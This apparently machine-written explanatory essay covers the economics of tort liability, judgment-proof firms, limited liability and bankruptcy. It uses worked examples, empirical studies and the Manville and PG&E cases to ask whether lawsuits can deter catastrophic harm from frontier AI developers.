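# Why liability law fails for uninsurable risks: bankruptcy, insurance limits and courts after a catastrophe

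## How liability is supposed to prevent harm

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue those who caused it for money. It covers most private lawsuits that are not about a broken contract, including those over car crashes, botched operations and defective water heaters. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of its principles case by case. Since the early 1970s, a school of lawyers and economists has argued that tort law also prevents accidents, because anyone who expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid causing it.

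That argument now matters for advanced AI. Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that little regulation yet applies to the most capable AI models before they cause harm, so for now they are governed mostly by tort law. Yet the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement that treats human extinction from AI as a risk on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, as the law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?*. No company could pay for harm on that scale. Whether the threat of a lawsuit can still restrain a company depends on how that threat works in ordinary cases, where the sums are modest and the courts are functioning.

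### From injury to payment

Suppose a driver looking at a phone hits a cyclist. The cyclist starts a lawsuit by filing a complaint, which describes the injury, explains how the driver caused it and asks the court for money. The two sides must then exchange documents and the names of witnesses, a stage called discovery. Many disputes settle around this point, and the "overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial, according to US Courts, the federal judiciary's information service.

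If the case does reach trial, the cyclist must prove four things, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023): that the driver owed the cyclist a duty of care, that the driver breached it, that the cyclist suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. The cyclist must show that the driver is more likely than not responsible, according to US Courts' *Civil Cases*.

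Causation is often the hard part of a liability claim. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two must be reasonably direct and foreseeable. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject, gives the example of a surgeon who operates carelessly on a patient who would have died anyway. The surgeon was at fault but owes nothing for the death. When the cause is uncertain, a defendant may pay too little or too much. If a factory's pollution causes 40 percent of the cancers in a town and no one can tell which, a court that applies the more-likely-than-not test to each patient will never hold the factory liable, but at 60 percent the factory will pay for every case. Courts have sometimes instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm.

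If the cyclist wins, the court enters a judgment establishing that the driver owes a certain sum. According to *How to collect a judgment*, from California Courts, the court will not collect the money for the winner. The winner has to find out what the debtor owns and then ask for an order that sends the sheriff to the debtor's bank or employer, or register a claim against the debtor's house. If the debtor files for bankruptcy, the winner cannot collect the judgment and has to protect the claim through the bankruptcy court, according to *Collection Basics*, from New York State Courts.

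### Fault, strict liability and damages

The cyclist's claim is for negligence, which makes people liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If the driver had been sober, attentive and within the speed limit, the cyclist would have no claim for the broken leg. Most tort cases follow this rule. Strict liability makes people liable for harm they cause no matter how much care they took. In one of Weil's examples, a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand owes you compensation even if the cage was sturdy. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and apply a version of it to sellers of defective products.

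Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current law. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. The first large batch of suits against chatbot makers, several of them over users' suicides, therefore raises the question of what a plaintiff must show about a company's internal conduct. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a flagrant malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to kill himself.

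A defendant who loses may have to pay two kinds of damages. Compensatory damages make good the claimant's harm. A careless builder who does $3,000 of damage to a house owes its owner $3,000, and an injured person may also recover for pain. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish or deter. Someone who punches a stranger in the face owes the dental bill, and a jury that finds malice may add punitive damages. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Weil explains that American courts require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and that the Constitution limits how far these may exceed the compensation. Weil would like to extend punitive damages to disasters that a company risked but happened to avoid.

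### The economic argument

The economic case for liability starts from a sum. Let *x* be what a company spends on care. Let *p(x)* be the probability of an accident at that level of spending; it falls as *x* rises, and each further dollar buys a smaller reduction. Let *H* be the harm, in money, if the accident happens. Then *p(x)H* is the expected harm, the average loss if the company ran the same risk many times over, and the full cost of the risk to everyone is

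*x + p(x)H*.

The best level of care minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents. It rarely eliminates accidents, because beyond some point an extra guard rail costs more than the injuries it prevents.

Take a firm that blasts rock near a house. The firm has $5 million in assets. An accident would destroy the house and do $1 million of harm, so the firm could pay in full. These are its choices for one job:

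| Spending on care, *x* | Probability of accident, *p(x)* | Expected harm, *p(x)H* | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| $40,000 | 1.5% | $15,000 | $55,000 |
| $60,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $70,000 |

With no liability, the firm would spend nothing on care, because the expected harm falls on the neighbour. Under strict liability, the firm pays for both care and expected damages, the total shown in the last column. It therefore spends $40,000 on care, which is also the best choice for everyone together.

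A negligence rule leads firms to take the same precautions. Suppose the court treats $40,000 of precautions as reasonable care. A firm that spends $40,000 pays nothing more if the house falls down. A firm that spends only $20,000 is at fault, and its expected bill, including damages, is $60,000. The firm therefore spends the $40,000. Shavell, who credits the result to work by Brown in 1973, shows that it holds generally, provided that the injurer weighs gains and losses by their averages and pays the whole of *H*. A company that could lose less than *H* would minimise a smaller total of precautions and expected damages.

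Insurance need not weaken the firm's incentive to take care. If an insurer can see how much care the firm takes, it will charge a premium of about *p(x)H*, and the firm will still choose the *x* that minimizes the total cost of care and premium.

The two rules can lead the firm to different decisions about whether to blast at all. Suppose the job is worth $50,000 to the firm before any spending on safety. Under strict liability, the firm faces a total cost of $55,000 and turns the job down. Under negligence, it takes the job, spends $40,000 on safety and keeps $10,000, but leaves the neighbour with an expected loss of $15,000. Together they are $5,000 worse off than if the firm had turned the job down. Shavell calls this the problem of activity levels. It arises because courts judge how carefully people do something but seldom whether, or how much, they should do it. The same problem arises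 with any precaution a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects this gap in negligence law to be wide for AI. When a large car hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It does not ask whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI company used the established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system while those techniques remained so weak. Weil therefore favours strict liability.

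Ramakrishnan disagrees because the model assumes that a firm collects all the benefit of its work, as the firm in the blasting example does. An AI developer may collect only part of it. For example, an AI system that can find software flaws helps some attackers, but it may help more defenders who pay the developer little or nothing. A company that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit will be too cautious. Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its makers believe, they will have ample reason to build it even after paying for its harms. That is plausible for AI as a whole but less so for a particular release whose benefits go mostly to others. On either view, liability does not deter a company that does not expect to pay.

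### Compensation and deterrence come apart

Liability has two main aims, to compensate victims and to deter harm, and a regime can achieve one while failing at the other. If a blasting firm takes reasonable care and its blasting still destroys a neighbour's house, negligence law has worked as a deterrent, but the neighbour gets nothing from the firm and needs their own insurance to cover the loss.

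Shavell suggests that lawsuits over car accidents may add little to safety, though he does not claim to have established this. Drivers already have strong reasons to be careful, since they may be hurt themselves or go to prison. When Shavell wrote, car accidents made up about half of all tort litigation in the United States. The suits do compensate injured people, but estimates for the liability system as a whole put its running costs at a dollar or more for each dollar that a victim receives.

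A public fund separates compensation from deterrence completely. Congress created one for the survivors of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Posner and Sunstein (2004), in *Dollars and Death*, report that it paid 2,878 families an average of about $2.1 million each. Such payments can help victims without taking any money from those who might cause the next disaster. Weil makes the same distinction for nuclear power, where American law caps what operators owe after an accident. In Weil's view, such a cap makes sense as part of a scheme to compensate victims but very little sense as a way to make operators careful.

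Deterrence therefore requires the firm to expect, when it decides how much to spend on care, that somebody will make it pay for the harm it causes. The money does not have to go to the victim. The blasting firm would spend the same amount on care if it had to pay the state $1 million for every house it destroyed.

### The price of a death

For a house, *H* is easy to find. For a death, governments use the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to preventing one death. They infer it from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, so it is not the price of any particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic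 Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department updates it for changes in prices and incomes.

Federal agencies differ in how they value life and health. The consumer product safety agency has dropped a plan to count a child's life at double the adult value (Federal Register, 2026). In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency was preparing to stop putting a money value on health benefits when setting air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*).

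Posner and Sunstein found that when someone is killed, courts in most American states count the income that person would have earned and the support the family has lost, but not the victim's own loss of years of life. A child's death therefore tends to bring a smaller award than a working adult's. Posner and Sunstein estimated that counting the victim's own loss would at least double the average award. Miller (2013), in *Potential Damages in Heavy Truck Crashes*, put the likely average compensation at between $3.5 million and $6 million per casualty, when the Transportation Department's figure was a little over $9 million. Both estimates are old, and individual awards vary enormously, but average awards clearly fall short of the full loss.

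The gap weakens deterrence even for a company that can pay every judgment against it. Suppose a precaution costs $80,000 and lowers the chance of one death by one percentage point. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, the precaution is worth $142,000, and the company should buy it. But if a court would award only $5 million for the death, the precaution saves the company $50,000 in expected damages, so a company that considers only its own finances won't buy it.

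### What the argument needs

For lawsuits to deter harm, damages must match the harm, and four other conditions must hold. First, someone must have a right to sue, and the likely award must exceed the cost of suing. Some harms fail this condition even in normal times. Weil points out, for example, that nobody could bring a tort suit over AI-driven interference in an election. Second, evidence must show that one defendant, or a few, more likely than not caused the harm. Third, the defendant must be able to pay, from its own assets or through an insurer. Fourth, there must be a working court, along with the sheriffs, banks and land registries needed to collect a judgment.

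Liability deters a company from taking a risk only if the company believes that, after an accident, the cause can be proved, the company will be able to pay and the courts will still function. These are usually safe assumptions when the harm is a broken leg or a ruined house. The following sections examine whether they hold for increasingly large disasters, up to human extinction.

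## Why a company ignores damage it could never pay for

The blasting firm could pay for the $1 million house it might destroy if it had $5 million, but not if it had $200,000. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. Rich companies can be judgment-proof too if the harm is large enough. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that liability for a drug's bad side effects or a release of radioactive material could use up everything a large company owns. He works out how a judgment-proof company will behave before an accident.

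### The sum with a cap

Let *A* be the company's assets, and suppose they are smaller than *H*, the harm an accident would do. A court can order the company to pay *H*, but the company can lose only *A*. Under strict liability it therefore minimises

*x* + *p(x)A*

when the best choice for everyone together minimises *x* + *p(x)H*. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000.

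The company will take too little care. Another dollar of precautions is worth spending if it lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar. It lowers society's expected loss by the fall in *p* multiplied by *H*, but the company's by the same fall multiplied by the smaller number *A*. Because each further dollar reduces *p* by less, the company stops spending before it reaches the best level for society, where −*p′(x)H* = 1. It stops where −*p′(x)A* = 1, or spends nothing if *A* is so small that even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

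In the blasting example, the accident would still do $1 million of harm and the precautions work as well as before, but now the firm's assets vary. Each cell gives the firm's own expected cost under strict liability.

| Firm's assets, *A* | No care | $20,000 of care | $40,000 of care | $60,000 of care | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $55,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 |
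| $600,000 | $60,000 | $44,000 | $49,000 | $66,000 | $20,000 |
| $200,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 | $43,000 | $62,000 | nothing |

The cap also leads firms to take on jobs they should refuse. A firm that could pay for the house turned down the $50,000 blasting job because the job costs $60,000, counting $20,000 of care and the full risk to the neighbour. The firm with $600,000 expects to pay only $44,000, so it accepts and expects to gain $6,000. The firm with $200,000 expects to gain $30,000 from a job that costs everyone together $100,000. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

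Negligence works better than strict liability at getting firms to take care. Suppose again that a court regards $40,000 of precautions as reasonable. The firm with $600,000 can spend $40,000 and owe nothing, or spend $20,000 and face a 4 percent chance of losing everything, for a total expected cost of $44,000. It takes reasonable care because the second $20,000 now removes its liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only made the loss less likely. With these numbers, firms with more than $800,000 take the right care under strict liability, and the threshold falls to $500,000 under negligence. Shavell proves that the advantage is general. The firm with $200,000 still takes no care, because risking everything it owns costs it only $20,000 on average.

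Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover against the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Someone who dislikes risk may still buy the policy, but Shavell shows that an injurer who cares only about the average outcome never will, which is one argument for compulsory insurance.

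Economists have disputed the claim that the cap always reduces care. Shavell treats care as effort, which leaves the firm's assets untouched. But if the firm pays for care in cash, a dollar spent on safety is a dollar it would otherwise lose to victims in an accident that bankrupts it. Beard showed in 1990 that such a firm might take more care than is best. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon reply in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (1997) that a firm run for its shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends to keep it from victims. A dollar spent on safety then costs the shareholders a full dollar whether or not an accident follows, so the firm again takes too little care. The reply is convincing for firms that pay out their profits, but less so for a company that keeps a large reserve for other reasons.

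### A trillion-dollar disaster

Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $3 billion a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $20 billion a year to $10 billion, so society would gain $10 billion a year by spending $3 billion.

The company has $200 billion in assets. Under strict liability, its expected loss is $4 billion a year without the precaution and $2 billion with it. The precaution costs $3 billion and saves the company only $2 billion, so the company declines it. Because the precaution reduces the expected loss by 1 percent of the company's assets, it would pay for itself only if the company had at least $300 billion.

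Another precaution might leave the chance at 2 percent but cut the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion. That would also save society $10 billion a year. It would save the company nothing, because either disaster would cost it $200 billion. The company would gain only if the damage fell below $200 billion. Shavell's model does not include this result because it fixes the size of the harm, but the result follows from the same cap, since the company's expected payment is *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A*.

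Many safety measures work by limiting damage. Examples include a containment building around a reactor, an evacuation plan, and a way to shut down an AI system that has already started to do harm. A company has no financial reason to buy such measures for a disaster that would cost far more than it could pay. It may even prefer a more dangerous design. This company would pay up to $2 billion a year for a change that halved the chance of disaster but made the disaster ten times as bad, even though the change would raise society's expected harm from $20 billion a year to $100 billion.

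A negligence rule could give the company a reason to take both precautions. If a court would treat the $3 billion measure as reasonable care, the company can buy it and owe nothing, or go without and face an expected loss of $4 billion. It would buy the measure as long as its assets exceeded $150 billion. It would also buy the measure that halves the damage, if that cost less than $4 billion a year. But this works only if the company expects a court to require that particular precaution. Weil doubts that courts would require more of an AI company than established safety techniques, which are unlikely to include an expensive measure that no competitor has adopted.

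### The cap in deaths

A listed company's market value is a rough upper limit on *A*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million. If courts charged that amount for every death, a disaster that killed about 123,000 people would use up the company's whole value, and one that killed ten times as many would cost it no more.

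The figure is approximate. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value at nearly the same share price, which implies fewer shares and lowers the limit to about 92,000 deaths. At $5 million a death, which is closer to what courts award, $1.75 trillion would cover 350,000 deaths, but only because the company would be paying too little for each one.

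Victims could collect much less than the company's market value, which is the price investors put on the profits they expect it to make in future. If one of its models had just killed 100,000 people, customers would leave, governments might forbid it to operate, and its shares would fall long before a court reached a verdict. The company could not then raise $1.75 trillion by selling new shares at the old price. If its value fell by 90 percent, the remaining $175 billion would cover about 12,300 deaths. If its only asset were the full $81 billion raised in the listing, it could pay for about 5,700.

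The shareholders would also have lost the rest of their investment, and the prospect of that loss gives them a reason to be careful. But customers and investors would cause that loss whatever the courts did. The company's effective liability, meaning what it can expect to pay after allowing for insolvency and court failure, is limited to what survives the disaster.

### Limited liability

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company, even if they are far richer than the company itself. If the $200 billion company does $1 trillion of harm, a pension fund that owns 1 percent of it loses a $2 billion stake but owes nothing towards the unpaid $800 billion.

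Limited liability benefits investors by letting them hold small stakes in hundreds of companies without watching each one's managers or knowing whether the other shareholders could pay their part of a debt. A bank that lends to a risky company can protect itself by charging more interest, but accident victims, whom lawyers call involuntary creditors, cannot, because they never agreed to deal with the company. Muchlinski (2010), in *Limited liability and multinational enterprises*, argues that the rule is especially unjust to them in corporate groups, where a parent company can place a separate legal entity between itself and the people it may harm.

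The best-known proposal for change, made by the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman in 1991, would make shareholders liable for tort damages a company cannot pay, each in proportion to the shares they own. The pension fund would then owe 1 percent of the missing $800 billion, or $8 billion, and would have a strong interest in the company's safety spending. Because no shareholder would have to pay another's portion, investors could still trade shares without checking one another's wealth.

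Critics replied that the rule would be hard to enforce. Joseph Grundfest argued that shares in dangerous companies would move to investors whom courts could not reach, or who had little else to lose. Janet Cooper Alexander doubted that a court in one American state could get jurisdiction over thousands of shareholders in other states. Both objections are about collecting from shareholders, so they are weaker when a parent company is a subsidiary's only shareholder. Akey and Appel (2021) note in *The Limits of Limited Liability* that many of the benefits of limited liability do not extend to parent companies. Even so, American courts normally "pierce the corporate veil" and hold a parent liable only if it has abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

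### Keeping assets out of reach

Companies can also lower *A* on purpose. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) begins with New York City's taxis, whose accidents rose sharply in the 1990s. Many victims won their cases but could collect nothing. A taxi's most valuable asset was its medallion, or licence, worth about $275,000, but owners had often borrowed so heavily against it that little of its value was left. Owners of large fleets also divided them among many companies with two or three medallions each, so that an accident in one cab put only that company's medallions at risk.

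Borrowing shields a company's assets from accident victims because a lender with a claim on a particular asset gets paid from it first. In Che and Spier's example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, earns $200 in fares, and may cause an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the medallion secures the loan, the victim can collect only the $200 in fares. If the entrepreneur also borrows against the fares and spends the money, the victim gets nothing, and the entrepreneur has no financial reason to drive carefully.

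A limited amount of secured borrowing can nevertheless improve safety. A lender who is sure of repayment charges no extra interest for the risk, so the entrepreneur keeps the full $200 if there is no accident. A lender who ranks behind the victim charges about 11 percent, which leaves the entrepreneur only $167. Suppose $18 worth of effort cuts the chance of an accident from 20 percent to 10 percent. An entrepreneur with $200 to lose makes the effort because it saves $20 on average, but one with $167 to lose would save only $16.70 and does not. Che and Spier would therefore protect secured lenders up to a fixed limit and rank any further lending behind the victims.

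Oil companies turned to other ways of avoiding liability when the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills in American waters. According to van 't Veld and colleagues, Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would ship less oil to the United States in tankers they owned or managed. For at least 10 cents a barrel, a Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea and carry the liability for it. The share of ocean-going tankers in the American trade owned by single-ship companies rose from 29.6 percent in 1980 to 45.5 percent in 1991, although much of that rise may have come before the act.

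A company can also sell the liability along with the asset. An oil well must be sealed at the end of its life, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. In *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Wells with little left to produce tended to pass to smaller firms. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later. Some sales make good sense, because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well profitable, but the pattern is also consistent with large firms passing on the cost of sealing.

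A frontier developer could do something similar by releasing its riskiest model through a subsidiary with few assets. The *A* in the sum would then be the subsidiary's assets, unless a court pierced the corporate veil and held the developer itself liable.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

If the cap on what a company can lose affects its behaviour, dangerous work should move to companies with few assets. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this shift in work that exposes people to slow-acting hazards, such as substances that cause cancer decades later. A large company can hand such work to a small one, which may no longer exist when the claims arrive. Ringleb and Wiggins compared the entry of small firms across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts were widening liability, and, according to Che and Spier, attributed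 a 20 percent rise in the number of small corporations to this outsourcing.

Counts of new firms are indirect evidence, because small firms can multiply for many other reasons, and later studies have produced different results. Brooks found in 2002 that oil companies had on the whole responded to greater liability by doing more of the work themselves. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared toxic releases across states as their liability laws changed. In its results, small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. It also found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe overall, so a cap on what firms can lose does not remove all deterrence.

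A Texas law passed in 2001 allowed a cleaner test. It required every oil and gas driller to post a bond or buy similar cover, so that money would be available for environmental damage even if the driller went bankrupt. Drillers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare firms already subject to the requirement with similar firms that were not yet subject to it.

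Many of these drillers were tiny, and a fifth of them took in less than about $27,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of sealing one well. In the year the rule took effect, the share of firms leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, almost entirely because smaller firms left. The exit rate rose from 16.5 percent to 28 percent among the smallest fifth and hardly changed among the largest fifth. The small firms that left tended to have the worst environmental records, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), and insurers based premiums partly on a driller's safety history.

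Boomhower found that after the Texas law took effect, the number of wells that departing firms abandoned unsealed fell by 65 percent for each lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25 percent. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, fell by 69 percent for each active drilling rig. The blowout figure is the least certain because it compares statewide totals before and after the law; with neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was 51 percent. Small firms also produced about 5 percent less, and larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Firms that could not pay for the damage had evidently been taking too little care and drilling too much, the two problems in Shavell's model.

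Akey and Appel studied the opposite kind of change, one that gave companies more protection. Under the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites, appeals courts in some parts of the United States held a parent company liable for its subsidiary's pollution if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Courts elsewhere held the parent liable only if there were grounds for piercing the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable only if a court could pierce the veil or if the parent had itself run the polluting site. The ruling therefore gave many parents new protection in regions that had used the broader tests and changed little elsewhere.

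Akey and Appel followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, comparing plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the regions where parents gained protection, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent over the next five years relative to the other regions. Plants there made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment showed no detectable change, so the extra pollution came from less care. It was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter. Investors seem to have recognized the case's value to parent companies, since shares in the most exposed parents rose about 1 percent more than expected around the oral arguments.

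Plants report these releases to the government themselves, so the measurements are imperfect. But misreporting could produce the result only if it changed with the ruling in some regions but not others.

### The threat of losing the whole company

Some disasters would destroy so much of a company's own value that its owners should want to prevent them whether or not a court could collect the full damages. The $3 billion precaution, for example, cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. If that disaster would wipe out Anthropic's entire $1.75 trillion market value, the precaution saves its shareholders $17.5 billion a year on average, so they should want it even if nobody could sue.

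Liability gives shareholders too little reason to prevent harm that far exceeds the value of their company. At $14.2 million per death, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion. Suppose a precaution costing $5 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of such a disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. It would be worth $14.2 billion a year to society but only $1.75 billion to the shareholders, so they would do better without it. They have good reason to fear losing the company, but that is the most they can lose, however many people the disaster kills.

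The argument also assumes that owners would experience the loss as ruin. A founder might, but an investment fund with 1 percent of its money in the company would lose only that 1 percent, and it might gain more from rapid growth than it loses from a small added chance of collapse. Managers have jobs and reputations to protect, but their pay can reward taking risks. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution came from companies whose executives gained most from a volatile share price, as holders of options do, because options pay out if the shares rise and cost nothing if they fall.

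Managers do react to the threat of ruinous claims, but not always by improving safety. *Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2010) studied companies whose workers had been exposed to newly identified carcinogens. These companies, especially the financially weak ones, tried to grow. Growth improves a company's chance of surviving the claims but does not help the workers.

The Texas drillers are the most direct evidence against the objection. Before 2002, a small driller that caused a serious blowout already stood to lose the whole business, yet small drillers' safety record improved when someone else had to guarantee payment for damage beyond what the business was worth. The objection is stronger for a large AI company such as Anthropic, which has far more to lose than a driller with $27,000 in revenue, but only as long as the possible harm doesn't exceed the company's value.

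Beyond that point, Shavell suggests, the fear of prison might deter people when the fear of losing their assets would not. But prison is expensive for the state, and prosecutors, like claimants, need a court that still works.

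## What bankruptcy does to victims' claims

A company that owes more than it can pay usually files for bankruptcy before creditors can have its property seized. From then on, one court controls what each victim gets and when. American companies that hope to survive use Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets them keep operating while they work out a plan to pay part of what they owe.

### The steps as a victim meets them

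Suppose a family's house burns down because a power company neglected its lines. The family sues and gets a spring trial date, but in January the company files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. The filing automatically halts every lawsuit against the company, including the family's, and the family becomes one creditor among many, alongside banks, bondholders and suppliers.

The court then sets a deadline for registering claims. After the Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, victims of its fires had until the end of that year to register. The Fire Victim Trust's *Basic Information* warns that anyone who missed the deadline gets nothing without special permission from the court.

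Thousands of separate trials would take decades, so the court or the negotiating parties estimate the total value of the victims' claims. The company then proposes a plan for paying its creditors. Secured lenders are paid first, up to the value of their collateral. Legal fees and other costs of the bankruptcy come next, along with some wages and taxes. Unsecured creditors, who normally include the victims, share what remains. Shareholders are supposed to get nothing until the creditors have been paid in full, but creditors can vote to accept less.

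If enough creditors vote for the plan and the judge approves it, the company leaves bankruptcy without its old debts. In large injury cases the plan often sends all the victims' claims to a trust, a separate fund with its own managers, and bars the victims from suing the company. The trust checks each victim's evidence, puts a value on the claim and pays a percentage of it.

### Sharing too little money

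Suppose a company has $100 million in assets. It owes a bank $40 million, secured on a factory worth at least that much, and owes its suppliers $20 million. It has also injured 180 people, each with a claim of $1 million. The bankruptcy costs $10 million. That leaves $50 million for $200 million of unsecured claims, so each unsecured creditor receives 25 cents on the dollar.

| Creditor | Owed | Paid | Share paid |
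|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $40 million | $40 million | 100% |
| Lawyers and other costs | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 180 victims | $180 million | $45 million | 25% |
| Suppliers | $20 million | $5 million | 25% |

Lawyers call this pro rata payment. Each victim gets $250,000. Without bankruptcy, the bank would still take its $40 million, and the other $60 million would go to whoever won and collected first. Sixty victims might be paid in full and the other 120 get nothing, depending on court schedules and how fast their lawyers worked. The early winners would also seize machinery and bank accounts, which could close a business that was worth more operating than broken up. In this example, the victims as a group receive $45 million in bankruptcy instead of $60 million, but 60 separate lawsuits would also have been expensive.

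Equal treatment is harder if some victims do not yet know they are ill. If another 200 people will develop $1 million claims over the next 20 years, the $50 million must cover $400 million of claims, and the trust should pay 12.5 percent from the start. If it pays the first group 25 percent, nothing will be left for the second.

### Asbestos claims that kept arriving

Asbestos fibres can cause cancer decades after someone breathes them in. Johns-Manville, once the largest asbestos producer in the United States, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 and was the first company to use Chapter 11 to create a fund for mass injury claims, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Nobody could sue it during the six years it spent in bankruptcy.

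The trust opened in 1988 with about $2.2 billion. Lederer (2005) told the US Senate in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* that the bankruptcy plan was based on a forecast of 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's whole life, all to be paid in full. More than 100,000 arrived within a year. In 1990 a court found that the trust could not pay everyone, and the trust made almost no payments until 1995, except to people in extreme hardship. It then paid 10 percent of each claim, and cut that to 5 percent in 2001 after another surge in claims.

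In 1983 the forecaster Alexander Walker predicted 45,000 claims, but warned that the total could pass 600,000 if people with only slight changes on an x-ray began to file. People eventually filed about 573,000 claims for conditions other than cancer. Lederer, the trust's finance chief, concluded that forecasters should give more weight to outcomes that look extreme.

The trust now pays 5.1 percent of a claim's value. It values a typical claim for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, at $350,000, so a patient receives $17,850, according to Mesothelioma Hope's *Johns Manville*. Patients can often claim from other companies' trusts as well, because most worked with several makers' products. Bankruptcy ended the race between lawsuits, but someone whom the trust paid in 1989 still received about twenty times as large a share as someone with the same illness receives today.

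The Manville trust has paid over $5 billion to more than a million claimants, according to *Johns Manville & Asbestos*, an account by the law firm Motley Rice. In 2024 it settled 13,572 claims for $49.5 million, an average of about $3,600. Lawyers would seldom sue for that amount, since Gilles (2006), in *The Judgment-Proof Society*, puts the smallest claim worth litigating at roughly $5,000. A trust with a standard form can therefore pay people who in practice would have got nothing from the courts.

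The Manville case is weaker as a deterrent. The old shareholders did lose money, since the trust took most of the company's shares. But the people who decided not to warn workers had mostly done so decades earlier, and the losses fell on whoever owned the shares in the 1980s. An executive in 1950 had little reason to fear a bankruptcy in 1982. Asbestos victims cannot sue the company, which now belongs to Berkshire Hathaway, no longer makes asbestos products and has more than $8 billion in annual sales, according to Motley Rice.

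Manville was still solvent when it filed, which suggests that companies might choose bankruptcy to limit what they owe victims. The bankruptcy scholar Lynn LoPucki predicted in 1996 that large corporations would increasingly use Chapter 11, together with subsidiaries and financial engineering, to escape tort claims, and called the result "the death of liability". Gilles reports that other scholars disputed whether large companies would do this. Manville's case supports both sides, because bankruptcy capped what the company would ever pay its victims. But its owners gave up most of their shares, which few would choose to do if they had a cheaper alternative.

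### Victims paid in the company's own shares

PG&E's victims fared much better than Manville's. The utility filed for bankruptcy with an estimated $30 billion in liabilities from fires in 2017 and 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E fire victims approve power giant's bankruptcy plan* (2020). It settled for $25.5 billion. Insurers and others that had already paid claims were to get $11 billion and public bodies $1 billion, according to PG&E's *Company on Track to Participate in New State Wildfire Fund*. The remaining $13.5 billion was for the victims, but half of it came as PG&E shares, which no other group had to accept.

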